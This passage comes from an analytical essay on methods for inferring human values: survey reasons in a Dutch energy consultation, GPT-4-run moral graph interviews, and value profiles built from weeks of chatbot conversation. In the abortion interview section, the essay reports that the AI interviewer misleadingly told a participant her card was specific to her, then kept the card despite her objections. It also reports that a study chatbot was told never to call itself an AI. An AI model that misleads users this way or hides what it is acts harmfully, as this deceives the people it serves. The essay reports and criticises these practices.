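Four annotators had found 18 values in the reasons. Liscio and colleagues kept five of the most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge of the energy system), cooperation, and self-determination (residents deciding for themselves). They left out "necessity", despite its 431 labels, because they didn't consider it a well-formulated value. Using five values makes the methods easier to follow, but the rankings leave out other concerns, such as sharing the profits fairly.

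### Why a choice doesn't reveal its reason

Suppose a household installs solar panels. They may have done it for sustainability, to save money, for both reasons, or for another reason, such as that their neighbours had them. Observing their other choices would help identify the reason. If they also switch to a green electricity tariff that costs more, saving money becomes a less likely explanation.

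But this only works if the household acts sensibly on what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that without some assumption about a person's rationality, no amount of observed behaviour reveals their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

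The opposite planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). A person who wants to protect the climate and acts sensibly would therefore make the same choice in every situation as one who wants to ruin it but always acts against that goal. We can't tell them apart by observing more of their behavior.

Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the backwards one, which only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. This part of the argument is less formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and someone could design a language that favours the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that can't come from behaviour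 alone.

Liscio and colleagues cite this result as one motive for using written reasons. But writing is also behaviour, and a person who always acted against their own aims might also write the opposite of what they meant. Written reasons help only if we assume they usually reflect what matters to the writer.

### Whether reasons show what people value

Liscio and colleagues base this assumption on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". For him, valuing something includes treating it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do. This differs from wanting it or believing that it is valuable, as a review of his book *Equality and Tradition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Someone may believe that opera is valuable without it ever affecting their decisions.

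Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, give the example of a woman who values online privacy. One would expect her to bring it up when she and her friends discuss people who share sensitive pictures. Someone who never treats privacy as relevant to any decision probably doesn't value it. The researchers infer that people who weigh their values before choosing will mention those values in their reasons. Their methods therefore prioritize the reason when it conflicts with the choice.

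The methods go further than Scheffler's premise in two ways. First, they try to rank a person's values, while the premise concerns whether the person holds a value. The woman might post a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her on that occasion, and still value privacy. Second, the methods rely on what a person typed into a survey, while the premise is about what the person considers. A resident might not mention cost because they think it's obvious or because they are in a hurry.

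A more basic objection is that stated reasons may be rationalisations. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments come from intuition rather than deliberation. On this view, a resident might support the municipality taking the lead because he doesn't want the hassle of organising things himself, then write about the need for clear leadership because it sounds better. He may not realise that this isn't his real reason. A council that believed him might draw up a strong central plan that he would hate because it required every household to fill in forms.

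Liscio and colleagues reply that they focus on valuing as a deliberative process, to support public participation and make it more legitimate, and aren't trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is reasonable if the council wants to know which considerations residents are willing to defend in public. But the researchers also expect the estimated priorities to help with long-term policy and similar future decisions, and for that purpose it matters whether the stated reason will guide the resident next time.

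### Five ways to rank a resident's values

Four of the five methods start from a value-option matrix, a table with a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it isn't. Liscio and colleagues gave every resident the same starting matrix. They entered a 1 wherever at least 20 reasons for an option, across all residents, had the value's label. This produced 21 links:

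| Option | Average points | Linked values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature |
| Energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, self-determination |
| Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation |

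Method C, the simplest way to use the matrix, relies on choices alone. It scores each value by adding up the points the resident gave to the options linked to it, then ranks the values by score. In matrix form, U = VO × C, where VO is the value-option matrix, C is the list of points and U is the list of scores.

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to an option linked to values A and B, and 40 to an option linked only to B. Adding up the points for each value gives A 60 and B 100, so B ranks first. But the resident's reason for supporting the first option mentions only A. If B played no part in that choice, the option's 60 points shouldn't count toward B. Removing them leaves B with 40, so A ranks first.

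The five methods treat this case differently, assuming that the resident gave no reason for the second option:

| Method | How it ranks values | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Adds up the points for each value's options | B first, 100 to 60 |
| M | Counts how often the reasons mention each value | A first, 1 mention to 0 |
| TB | Starts from C's ranking and uses the reasons to break ties | B first, since there is no tie |
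| MC | Starts from C's ranking and drops links that conflict with the reasons | A first, 60 to 40 |
| MO | Drops links when reasons for different options conflict | B first, since there is only one reason |

Method MC applies the rule in the example under narrower conditions. It drops a value from an option only if that value currently ranks above one that the resident mentioned for the option. According to the researchers' description, the value must also be absent from all of the resident's reasons. If the resident had mentioned B when explaining the second option, MC would keep both of B's links and B would stay first. The printed algorithm omits this second condition and would still drop one of those links, so anyone reusing the method must choose which version to follow.

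Method MO deals with conflicts between a person's reasons. Suppose a resident divides 100 points among policy options. She gives 50 to the municipality taking the lead, citing leadership, 30 to residents doing it themselves, citing self-determination, and 20 to the market, without a reason. Her first reason suggests that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, and her second suggests the reverse. MO treats a value as relevant to an option only if she mentioned it for that option, so it drops self-determination from the municipality option and leadership from the residents' option.

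She may not be contradicting herself. She might want the municipality to run the grid and residents to decide about their own roofs. In that case her priorities differ between two parts of the same policy. The adjusted matrix keeps this difference, but the final ranking loses it by combining the two parts.

Liscio and colleagues also ran MO, MC and TB one after another, using each result as the starting point for the next. These are the resident's scores at each stage:

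| Value | Choices alone | After MO | After MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Nature and landscape | 80 | 80 | 0 |

MO on its own makes the estimate worse here. It only drops values that a person has mentioned for another option, so the two values this resident cared enough to write about fall to the bottom. Three unmentioned values rank above them, and MC then drops those three from the first two options. Leadership then ranks first and self-determination second. TB changes nothing, because the only remaining tie is between two values she didn't mention.

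The result fits what she wrote, although it also gives nature a score of zero. She never said she didn't care about the landscape. Across all residents, the combined method removed an average of about five of the 21 starting links.

### What the starting matrix hides

Some of method C's weaknesses come from this particular matrix, not from using choices to estimate priorities. Cost-effectiveness is linked to every option, so all of every resident's points count toward it. It therefore ranks first or joint first whatever a resident chooses, even if they care nothing about money.

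The first two options have identical links, which is a bigger problem. A resident who gives all 100 points to the municipality and one who gives all 100 to residents acting for themselves get the same result, a five-way tie. Their choices are clearly evidence about how they value leadership and self-determination, but the matrix discards it. Every option linked to leadership is also linked to cooperation, so method C can never rank leadership above cooperation.

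Yes-or-no links cause much of this loss. Leadership appeared in 349 reasons for the municipality option and 40 for the residents' option, but the binary matrix records both as 1. A matrix that used the share of reasons mentioning each value would distinguish the two options. Liscio and colleagues suggest looking for alternatives to the binary matrix, and note that it also can't show when an option works against a value.

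The difference between the methods could matter a lot to a council. On average, method C ranked leadership last, though not significantly below self-determination, while method M ranked it first. Depending on the method, the same residents would seem to care least or most about having someone in charge.

### How the rankings compared with human judgment

To compare the methods, Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators to judge the priorities of a sample of residents. Both evaluators knew the survey and had experience with values. They saw each resident's choices and reasons, but not the estimated rankings. For up to four pairs of values per resident, they said that one value mattered more to that person, that both mattered equally, or that they didn't know.

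They made 1,047 comparisons, of which 766 remained after the researchers removed the "don't know" answers. Both evaluators had judged 269 of the same pairs. They agreed on only 122 of these, or 45 per cent, with a kappa of 0.247. The table shows how often each method matched them:

| Method | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Pairs on which both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO, MC and TB combined | 63.0% | 50.9% | 71.3% |
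| M (reasons alone) | 60.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| MC | 55.0% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| TB | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
| C (choices alone) | 23.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% |
| MO | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% |

The researchers emphasise that the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. (Siebert and colleagues had reported 3.31 times, using a slightly different matrix.) But the problems with the matrix make choices alone a weak baseline. TB changes only ties, yet it raised the number of matches from 33 to 54 out of 122, so much of method C's low score came from leaving values tied.

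The comparison with method M is more informative: the combined method matched 87 of the 122 shared judgments and M matched 84, so the points added almost nothing once the reasons were available. Liscio and colleagues say they would need other data to confirm even this small advantage. Running MC before MO made a similar difference, lowering the match from 71.3 to 68 per cent.

None of these percentages is a general accuracy rate. The researchers selected pairs from rankings on which the methods differed, so the test left out easier cases where all the methods would have agreed. The main comparison also used only pairs on which the two evaluators agreed, which removed more than half of the pairs both had judged, presumably including many of the hardest.

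The evaluators were also readers, not the residents, and may have relied mainly on the written reasons. A method that relies on the same reasons will match the evaluators' judgments well whether or not the reasons are true. If the man who wanted to avoid hassle wrote about leadership, the evaluators and the method would probably make the same mistake. The study is therefore good evidence only that written reasons help a program interpret people as other people do.

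### Asking the people whose answers conflict most

A council could settle such doubts by asking the residents, as the software agent would in the example of Amber, but questions take time and it can't ask everyone. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed a disambiguation strategy of first asking the people whose choices and reasons conflict most.

They see two possible causes of a conflict. The program may have misread the reason, and the resident can then correct it. Or the conflict may be real, because the resident links the option to different values than the matrix does, or doesn't act on their own values. A question might then prompt the resident to reflect and change their choice or add to their reasons.

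The strategy ranks each resident's values twice, by choices alone (method C) and by reasons alone (method M), and measures how far apart the two rankings are. It uses the Kemeny distance:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |x(C)ⱼₖ − x(M)ⱼₖ|

Here x is 1 if a ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if below, and 0 if they tie. So each pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings order it in opposite ways, and 1 if only one of them has a tie. Five values form ten pairs, so the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

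Asking the right people first could also help to interpret everyone else's reasons, because each corrected label becomes an example for the model that detects values in them, here RobBERT, a Dutch relative of BERT. This is a form of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next so that it can learn from fewer of them. Active learning usually chooses texts based on the model's performance. Uncertainty sampling, a common approach, picks the texts whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. The disambiguation strategy instead picks the people whose estimated priorities are most inconsistent.

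### The experiment and its result

Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy on the finished survey, using the annotators' existing labels in place of answers from residents. They set aside 10 per cent of the residents for testing and first trained RobBERT on the reasons given by 10 per cent of the rest. In each of five rounds, they used the strategy to choose another 39 people, or 5 per cent, and added the labels for everything those people had written. They repeated the procedure ten times with different test groups.

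The researchers compared the strategy with two alternatives. One chose 39 people at random in each round, and the other used uncertainty sampling to choose 145 reasons, regardless of who had written them. For each approach, they measured how well the model labelled the test residents' reasons and how close the resulting rankings came to those from a model trained on all the data.

All three approaches improved quickly and at much the same rate. With around 30 per cent of the reasons, each came close to the F1 of 0.64 that the model reached with all of them. The rankings improved too, again with no significant difference between the approaches. With about 15 per cent of the reasons, uncertainty sampling gave slightly worse rankings than the two approaches that chose people, though its F1 was almost identical. Keeping a person's reasons together may therefore help, but the difference was too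 small to support a firm conclusion.

Liscio and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the rankings depend mainly on how many reasons the model labels correctly, and none of the approaches noticeably improved its labeling. Other research has found that active learning sometimes does no better than random selection. The second is that the distance between the two rankings may be a poor way to choose whom to ask. That distance averaged 8.0 even with the annotators' own labels, so large distances were common and didn't necessarily mean the model had made a mistake.

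The way the distance treats ties probably contributed. If a resident's reasons mention none of the five values, method M ties all five. The distance between that ranking and one without ties is 10, which is above average, even though nothing the resident wrote conflicts with their choices. The strategy did tend to pick people who had written fewer reasons than average, which gave the model less text to learn from in each round. The starting matrix may also have distorted the distances. Method C ranks cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everyone, so anyone who wrote only about other values would seem to contradict their own choices.

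The experiment also couldn't test how the strategy might help the people it selects, because the researchers measured rankings only for test residents, whom the strategy never chose. A resident who corrects a label should immediately get a more accurate ranking, even if the correction does little to improve the rankings of anyone else. The annotators' labels could replace only residents' answers about what a reason meant. They couldn't show whether the woman who wrote about both leadership and self-determination would change how she had divided her points, or explain that she wanted the municipality to run the grid and residents to decide about their roofs.

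## Interviewing people about specific dilemmas with a chatbot

A chatbot can ask people what they mean while they are still there, which was not possible with the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân because their survey was over before the analysis began. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) used GPT-4 to interview about 500 Americans on how ChatGPT should answer a contested request. GPT-4 asked openly about values, whereas in *AI and My Values* (2026) a model inferred them from casual conversation.

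Each participant picked one of three requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and the median session took 15 minutes. OpenAI funded the work, which aimed to produce a set of values that developers could train a model to follow.

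### From an opinion to what a person attends to

Klingefjord and colleagues define "value" more narrowly than Schwartz does. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count only criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cherishes about the friendship.

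The interviewer therefore tries to find out what people pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. It records the answer on a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. A familiar value such as honesty can become several different cards, because one person who prizes it may attend to the limits of their evidence and another to whether their words feel true to themselves.

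GPT-4 had several ways to get from an opinion to such a list. It could ask about a similar choice or a story from the person's own life. If the person gave a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. If they had no story, it could ask about someone they admired and what that person would attend to. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

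### One interview about abortion

One woman began with "Do what Jesus would want you to do" and called abortion murder. A language model rated this the most ideological of all the opening answers about abortion. The chatbot asked for a decision she had based on these beliefs, and she replied with the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said she had once thought she was pregnant while in college. She was already a Christian, but she was more concerned about herself at the time and would have had an abortion.

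The chatbot asked what stood out about that time. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. She remembered how scared she had been and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome. Now she thought about how others would feel. She also said the Bible kept her on the right path. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes.

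It then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card listed four items: situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

She had begun with a slogan and, in answer to the questions, described a real dilemma. The card omits most of what she described, including her fear, her concern for other people and her change of mind. It also refers to loyalty and blessing, which she had never mentioned.

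She accepted the card only for Christians, because she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, since the researchers wanted the cards for one model that would serve everybody. She refused again. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without changing the card.

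### Merging cards that mean the same

The way the researchers merged duplicates may explain the poor fit. After an interview, the program wrote a card. Before showing it, the program looked for earlier cards with similar embeddings, and a language model judged whether any of them expressed the same value. Two cards counted as the same only if their lists directed a person's attention to exactly the same things, at roughly the same level of detail, and if the people behind them would probably feel that either card fully captured what they cared about.

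If the program found a match, the participant saw the earlier card instead of the new one. So the woman may have been correcting a card from somebody else's interview, though Klingefjord and colleagues don't say whether this happened. Merging reduced the collection to 85 cards.

### Asking whether someone became wiser

The cards alone don't show which value should come first when two conflict. The researchers wanted to know whether people see one value as an improvement on another, so they didn't just count votes for each card. They define one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other concerns.

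GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards that might be related in this way and wrote a short story about each. One pair, in the context of motivation, was "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". The model first named a good that both values served, personal growth and achievement. It then identified what moving from discipline to curiosity had clarified and how each item on the discipline card would change. In the finished story, the narrator had relied on routines and felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, the narrator concluded that curiosity works better than discipline.

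Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same experiment, describes how the researchers turned these votes into links. They dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers varied widely. They also distinguished a gain in wisdom from a change of focus. Participants saw no gain in wisdom in moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, since both matter in their own way.

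"Religious Adherence" ended up in a group of linked cards about religion. The highest-ranked card in that group, "Faith-anchored personal growth", would have ChatGPT consider the user's relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. This card is closer to the woman's story of maturing in her faith than her own card is. But it is very different from her first answer, because a model that followed it could support whatever choice the girl made according to her conscience.

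### Why each link has a context

The resulting moral graph consists of cards joined by arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues define it as G = (S, C, U, V, E), where S is the set of requests, C the contexts, U the participants, V the cards and E the arrows. An arrow (c, v₁, v₂) means that participants judged v₂ wiser than v₁ in context c. A language model wrote the contexts, which are short phrases such as "When advising someone in distress".

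Discipline can then rank below curiosity when a child lacks motivation and above it when, say, the child is playing near a busy road. Both links can stay because they apply in different contexts. Without contexts, they would contradict each other, and the researchers' rules would remove them as a disagreement.

The researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the top card in each context. In its usual form, each item gets a base score of 0.15 plus 85 per cent of the score of every item that links only to it. Suppose cards A and B both link to card C, and C links to D. A and B score 0.15 each. C scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.494. D ranks first, although more cards link directly to C, because D is an improvement on C, which is an improvement on both A and B.

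Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card among these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it concerns only one card, which came from about 13 interviews.

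### How many people approved

Most participants approved of the result:

| What participants agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| The merged card represented them well | 95% |
| They felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Their card had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

For the question about fairness, participants saw their own card alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. An appendix to the paper describes the 89 per cent differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can accept that their card lost fairly and still think it was the better one. The figure is therefore safer to read as a measure of perceived fairness.

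The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats produced slightly different cards but often agreed that a third card was wiser than either. Of 71 possible links with enough votes, only 2 were dropped because people disagreed about the direction. (The later paper counts 100 links in the final graph.) Participants agreed about what ChatGPT should take into account, but they still held different views on abortion itself. They also hadn't used a model trained on the graph, and the researchers expect satisfaction to drop once it has consequences that some people dislike.

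### Whether the interviewer changes the answer

In the abortion interview, the chatbot suggested that the Bible made the woman feel "more aligned" with her values, and she agreed. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later defence of the approach, that after a long dialogue it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They treat this as a fault of methods that collect free text, and argue that a fixed format for values helps to filter out slogans and social pressure. But a values card also comes out of a long dialogue, and its format can't show whether the user or the chatbot supplied the words.

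The original paper's main defence is that the interviewer asks about choices people have really made, since it is harder to invent what you paid attention to in a past decision than to repeat a slogan. This is plausible, and the woman's story would have been an odd thing to make up. But asking about real choices protects the story better than the card, because the model writes the card.

Careful instructions don't remove the interviewer's influence either. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to surveys about immigration and tariffs, some with an AI interviewer instructed to ask no leading questions and at most three follow-ups. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to it before giving their rating were 0.35 points more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants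 stay under certain conditions. Their views on tariffs didn't change.

The interview also affected the reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs mentioned domestic production more often if they had already ticked an answer, and protecting jobs more often if the interview came first. A program that inferred values from those reasons could give the same person different profiles depending on the order of the questions.

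Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) argue that AI interviews avoid priming people as long as the questions are non-leading. The immigration result counts against this, though the interviewer may not have pushed anyone. The interviewer had to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, and that may have been enough to make them reconsider. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that people may not call all their values to mind when they make a judgment, especially if little depends on it. An interview may therefore bring out a value that a quick answer missed. But it may also prompt people to make up a reason for a judgment they have already made, as Haidt's account of moral judgment would predict, and the transcript would look much the same in either case.

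The problem is more pressing now that such interviews are easy to run at scale, because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias if the interviewer nudges everyone the same way. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a chatbot interviewed people in 159 countries. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, they took part within a single week, and Claude also classified their answers.

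### Approval and politeness

People may also approve a card because agreeing is easier than objecting. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that its size in humans is about 10 per cent.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, found something similar in a survey of 1,800 Americans. For one group, a chatbot sorted each written answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. Depending on the question, respondents confirmed 92 to 96 per cent of its categories, while independent coders agreed with only 61 to 91 per cent. Respondents know better than coders what they meant, which may explain part of the gap. That is a less convincing explanation for why coders put 10 to 40 per cent of answers under "none of the above" when fewer than 5 per cent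 of respondents chose it.

Even if politeness added ten points to the moral graph results, nearly four in five participants would still have felt represented. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison studies with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. The interviews scored higher on every relevant question, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the whole result. But Pol.is has no interviewer, so the higher scores could partly reflect a wish to please the chatbot. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) cites evidence that an interviewer's presence makes people more engaged and also more likely to give socially desirable answers.

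A simple test would show some participants a card from a randomly chosen interview. If 60 per cent said it represented them, the 95 per cent for merged cards would be much less impressive. A stricter test would use the card to predict what the person says later. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) took this approach with a role-playing game about privacy. A language model read the players' accounts of the game and predicted their answers to ten yes-or-no questions asked a few days later.

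Politeness wasn't the problem in the abortion interview. The woman objected twice, and the chatbot kept the card anyway.

### The moral theory behind "wiser"

The method assumes that a rule or slogan usually rests on a personal value that others can relate to, and that most conflicts disappear once people find that value. Someone who believes that God forbids abortion may reject this assumption, because the commandment itself may be her reason, with no further good behind it. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that a rule doesn't always rest on a value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else the person cares about. The resulting card leaves out what the person would rank first.

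Edelman and colleagues reply that the method restricts only the form of values, not their content, much as grammar restricts sentences without deciding what people say. The comparison is partly fair, since the cards include both religious adherence and autonomy, but the form still affects which views end up on cards. The woman insisted that only one faith is true, which is harder to fit on a card than the idea that ChatGPT should consider each user's own faith.

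The stories may also favour one side. The discipline story begins with an exhausted narrator, but GPT-4 could as easily have written about someone who chased one interest after another and finished nothing until they learned discipline. If participants also called that narrator wiser, their votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. The researchers don't report such a comparison. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could influence the votes, and suggest replacing its stories with real ones from participants' interviews. The concern is realistic, because *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice influenced whether people would sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument.

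It is also unclear whether a model trained on the graph would give better answers. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a plan to train one and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the project's final report gives no results. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described this family of methods as "mostly theoretical".

### One request per person

The moral graph allows priorities to differ between contexts, but it combines the votes of many people. Each participant discussed only one request, so the experiment can't show whether the woman who put religious adherence first for the abortion question would have done the same for the homework question.

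One result from Klingefjord and colleagues bears on whether values carry over between situations. They showed participants a mixture of cards from all three requests and asked which would be wise to apply to the request they had chosen. Participants picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their own request and 38.3 per cent of those written for the others. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. But the program had selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which would have made the two groups of cards more alike. The result also fits poorly with the claim that the cards capture what is specific to a context. If a card from the question about rioters' weapons applies just as well to a girl considering an abortion, it may describe good advice in general.

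## Building one profile from weeks of chatbot conversation

The moral graph interviews took about 15 minutes and covered one dilemma per person, which is too little for a profile of someone's values. Yun, Su and Wang collected far more text for *AI and My Values*. Twenty people chatted for weeks with Day, a chatbot that acted as a friend. A language model then used each person's transcripts to answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire as that person would. Participants examined the model's inferences in interviews of about two hours. The researchers call their method the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

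The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, though their nationalities and occupations varied. On average, each sent 159 messages to Day over 24 days and spent 3.3 hours chatting.

### From small talk to 57 answers

Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to be curious, to have opinions and a body, and never to call itself an AI. The instructions didn't mention values, which were supposed to emerge from ordinary talk about work, friends and food. But at the start of a session, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day. In one version of Gemini's prompt, the researchers asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values", so the talk was probably less casual than it looked.

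Gemini also analysed the transcripts, picking the two most relevant topics from each short, overlapping window of messages (1 to 4, then 4 to 7, and so on). An appendix instead describes windows of 20 to 30 exchanges. The program merged topics with similar embeddings and assigned the rest to six areas of life: people, lifestyle, education, work, culture and leisure. Each topic got a sentiment score, a written explanation and links to the messages behind it. A participant who wondered why "public napping" appeared under education could click on it and read the evidence.

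For the questionnaire, Gemini received the conversation history and one item at a time, such as "It is important to her to be humble". For each item, it gave a score from 1 to 6, a reply in the person's voice, a confidence level and supporting evidence.

The researchers then turned the person's answers and Gemini's into charts of 19 values. Each value's score is the average of its three items minus the average of all 57, which corrects for people who rate everything high or low. Suppose a woman rates the three tradition items 5, 4 and 3, and her average over all items is 4.5. Her centred score for tradition is 4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5. Gemini gives her 3 for each tradition item and 3.4 overall, so its centred score is −0.4. The uncentred scores are one point apart, but tradition is slightly below her average in both charts.

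### How closely Gemini matched the participants

The table compares the uncentred ratings item by item. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so an answer 3 points off counts nine times as much as one that is 1 point off.

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Conformity (not upsetting others) | 57.1% | 0.37 |
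| Stimulation | 61.9% | 0.37 |
| Universal concern | 57.1% | 0.35 |
| Caring | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Hedonism | 65.1% | 0.33 |
| Self-directed action | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Personal security | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Nature | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Dependability | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Dominance | 55.6% | 0.23 |
| Tolerance | 76.2% | 0.19 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Conformity (rules) | 57.1% | 0.12 |
| Resources | 49.2% | 0.11 |
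| Societal security | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-directed thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

(The percentages all fit 63 answers per value, which would mean 21 people rather than 20. The researchers don't explain the difference.)

On average, 30 per cent of Gemini's answers matched exactly and 64 per cent came within one point. The 64 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two random picks from 1 to 6 would be within a point of each other 44 per cent of the time. Kappa averaged about 0.25.

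Self-directed thought shows why the two columns can differ so much. If nearly everyone rates independent thinking highly and Gemini does too, most of Gemini's answers will be close, but they won't show which participants care about it most. The participants' own answers to the three items on this value were also inconsistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to related items agree, was only 0.18, so there was hardly any stable difference between people for Gemini to detect.

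Humility had the highest kappa, although it was one of the two values that readers of posts on X disagreed about most. Weeks of conversation may reveal humility better than a single post does, but with so few participants the result could also be due to chance.

Yun and colleagues report that Gemini overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, without saying by how much. They suspect that its training data biased it towards openness to change. The models that labelled Russian texts for Chetvergov and colleagues erred in the same direction. But the participants may also have said little about tradition, in which case a better model couldn't recover how much they valued it. Only 6 per cent of the extracted topics concerned culture.

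The rank correlation between the inferred and self-reported value scores was about 0.58. Some of this correlation may not reflect the individual, because most people value caring more than power, and a profile of a typical student would probably correlate with most participants' questionnaires. The researchers could have tested this by comparing each questionnaire with the profile inferred from someone else's chats, but they don't report doing so.

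### Thirteen convinced, fifteen unpersuaded by the chart

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. But when they compared the two charts without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 chose the one from their own questionnaire. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked that chart only about 2 per cent of the time. The abstract mentions how many participants agreed but not the result of the chart comparison.

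The two results are compatible, since someone can believe that AI understands values and still prefer their own answers. But participants chose between the charts before they saw the labels and Gemini's reasoning, and completed the final survey after reading that reasoning, which some found very persuasive. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. Gemini rated it 2 for him because the subject had never come up, and explained in his voice that it was "not really something I think about". He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

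His original 5 may have been careless, but the researchers suspect automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment. Either way, his reaction shows why agreement after reading an explanation is weak evidence that the inference was right, so the blind choice is the better test of the profile.

Another blind test suggests that the weeks of chat added little to the questionnaire. Participants read four AI-written answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how much each answer sounded like them. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers based on the person's chats averaged 77 and answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores averaged 73. Answers based on a random profile averaged 51, and answers meant to be the person's opposite averaged 35. The chat-based answers also copied the person's writing style, which gave them an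 advantage because participants rated style and content together.

### What Gemini got wrong

Many errors came from Gemini reading too much into small details. One participant rated the importance of being wealthy at 5, and Gemini gave him 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Another enjoyed teasing Day and "psychoanalysing" it, which Gemini took as evidence that he wanted to control people. It gave him 5 for that item, although he had given himself 2.

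Gemini also confused feelings with values. One woman had told Day she was embarrassed to exist, and Gemini gave her a 6 for how important it is to her never to be shamed. She had given herself a 3 and said she doesn't really care what others think of her. A person can feel ashamed often without making it a priority to avoid shame.

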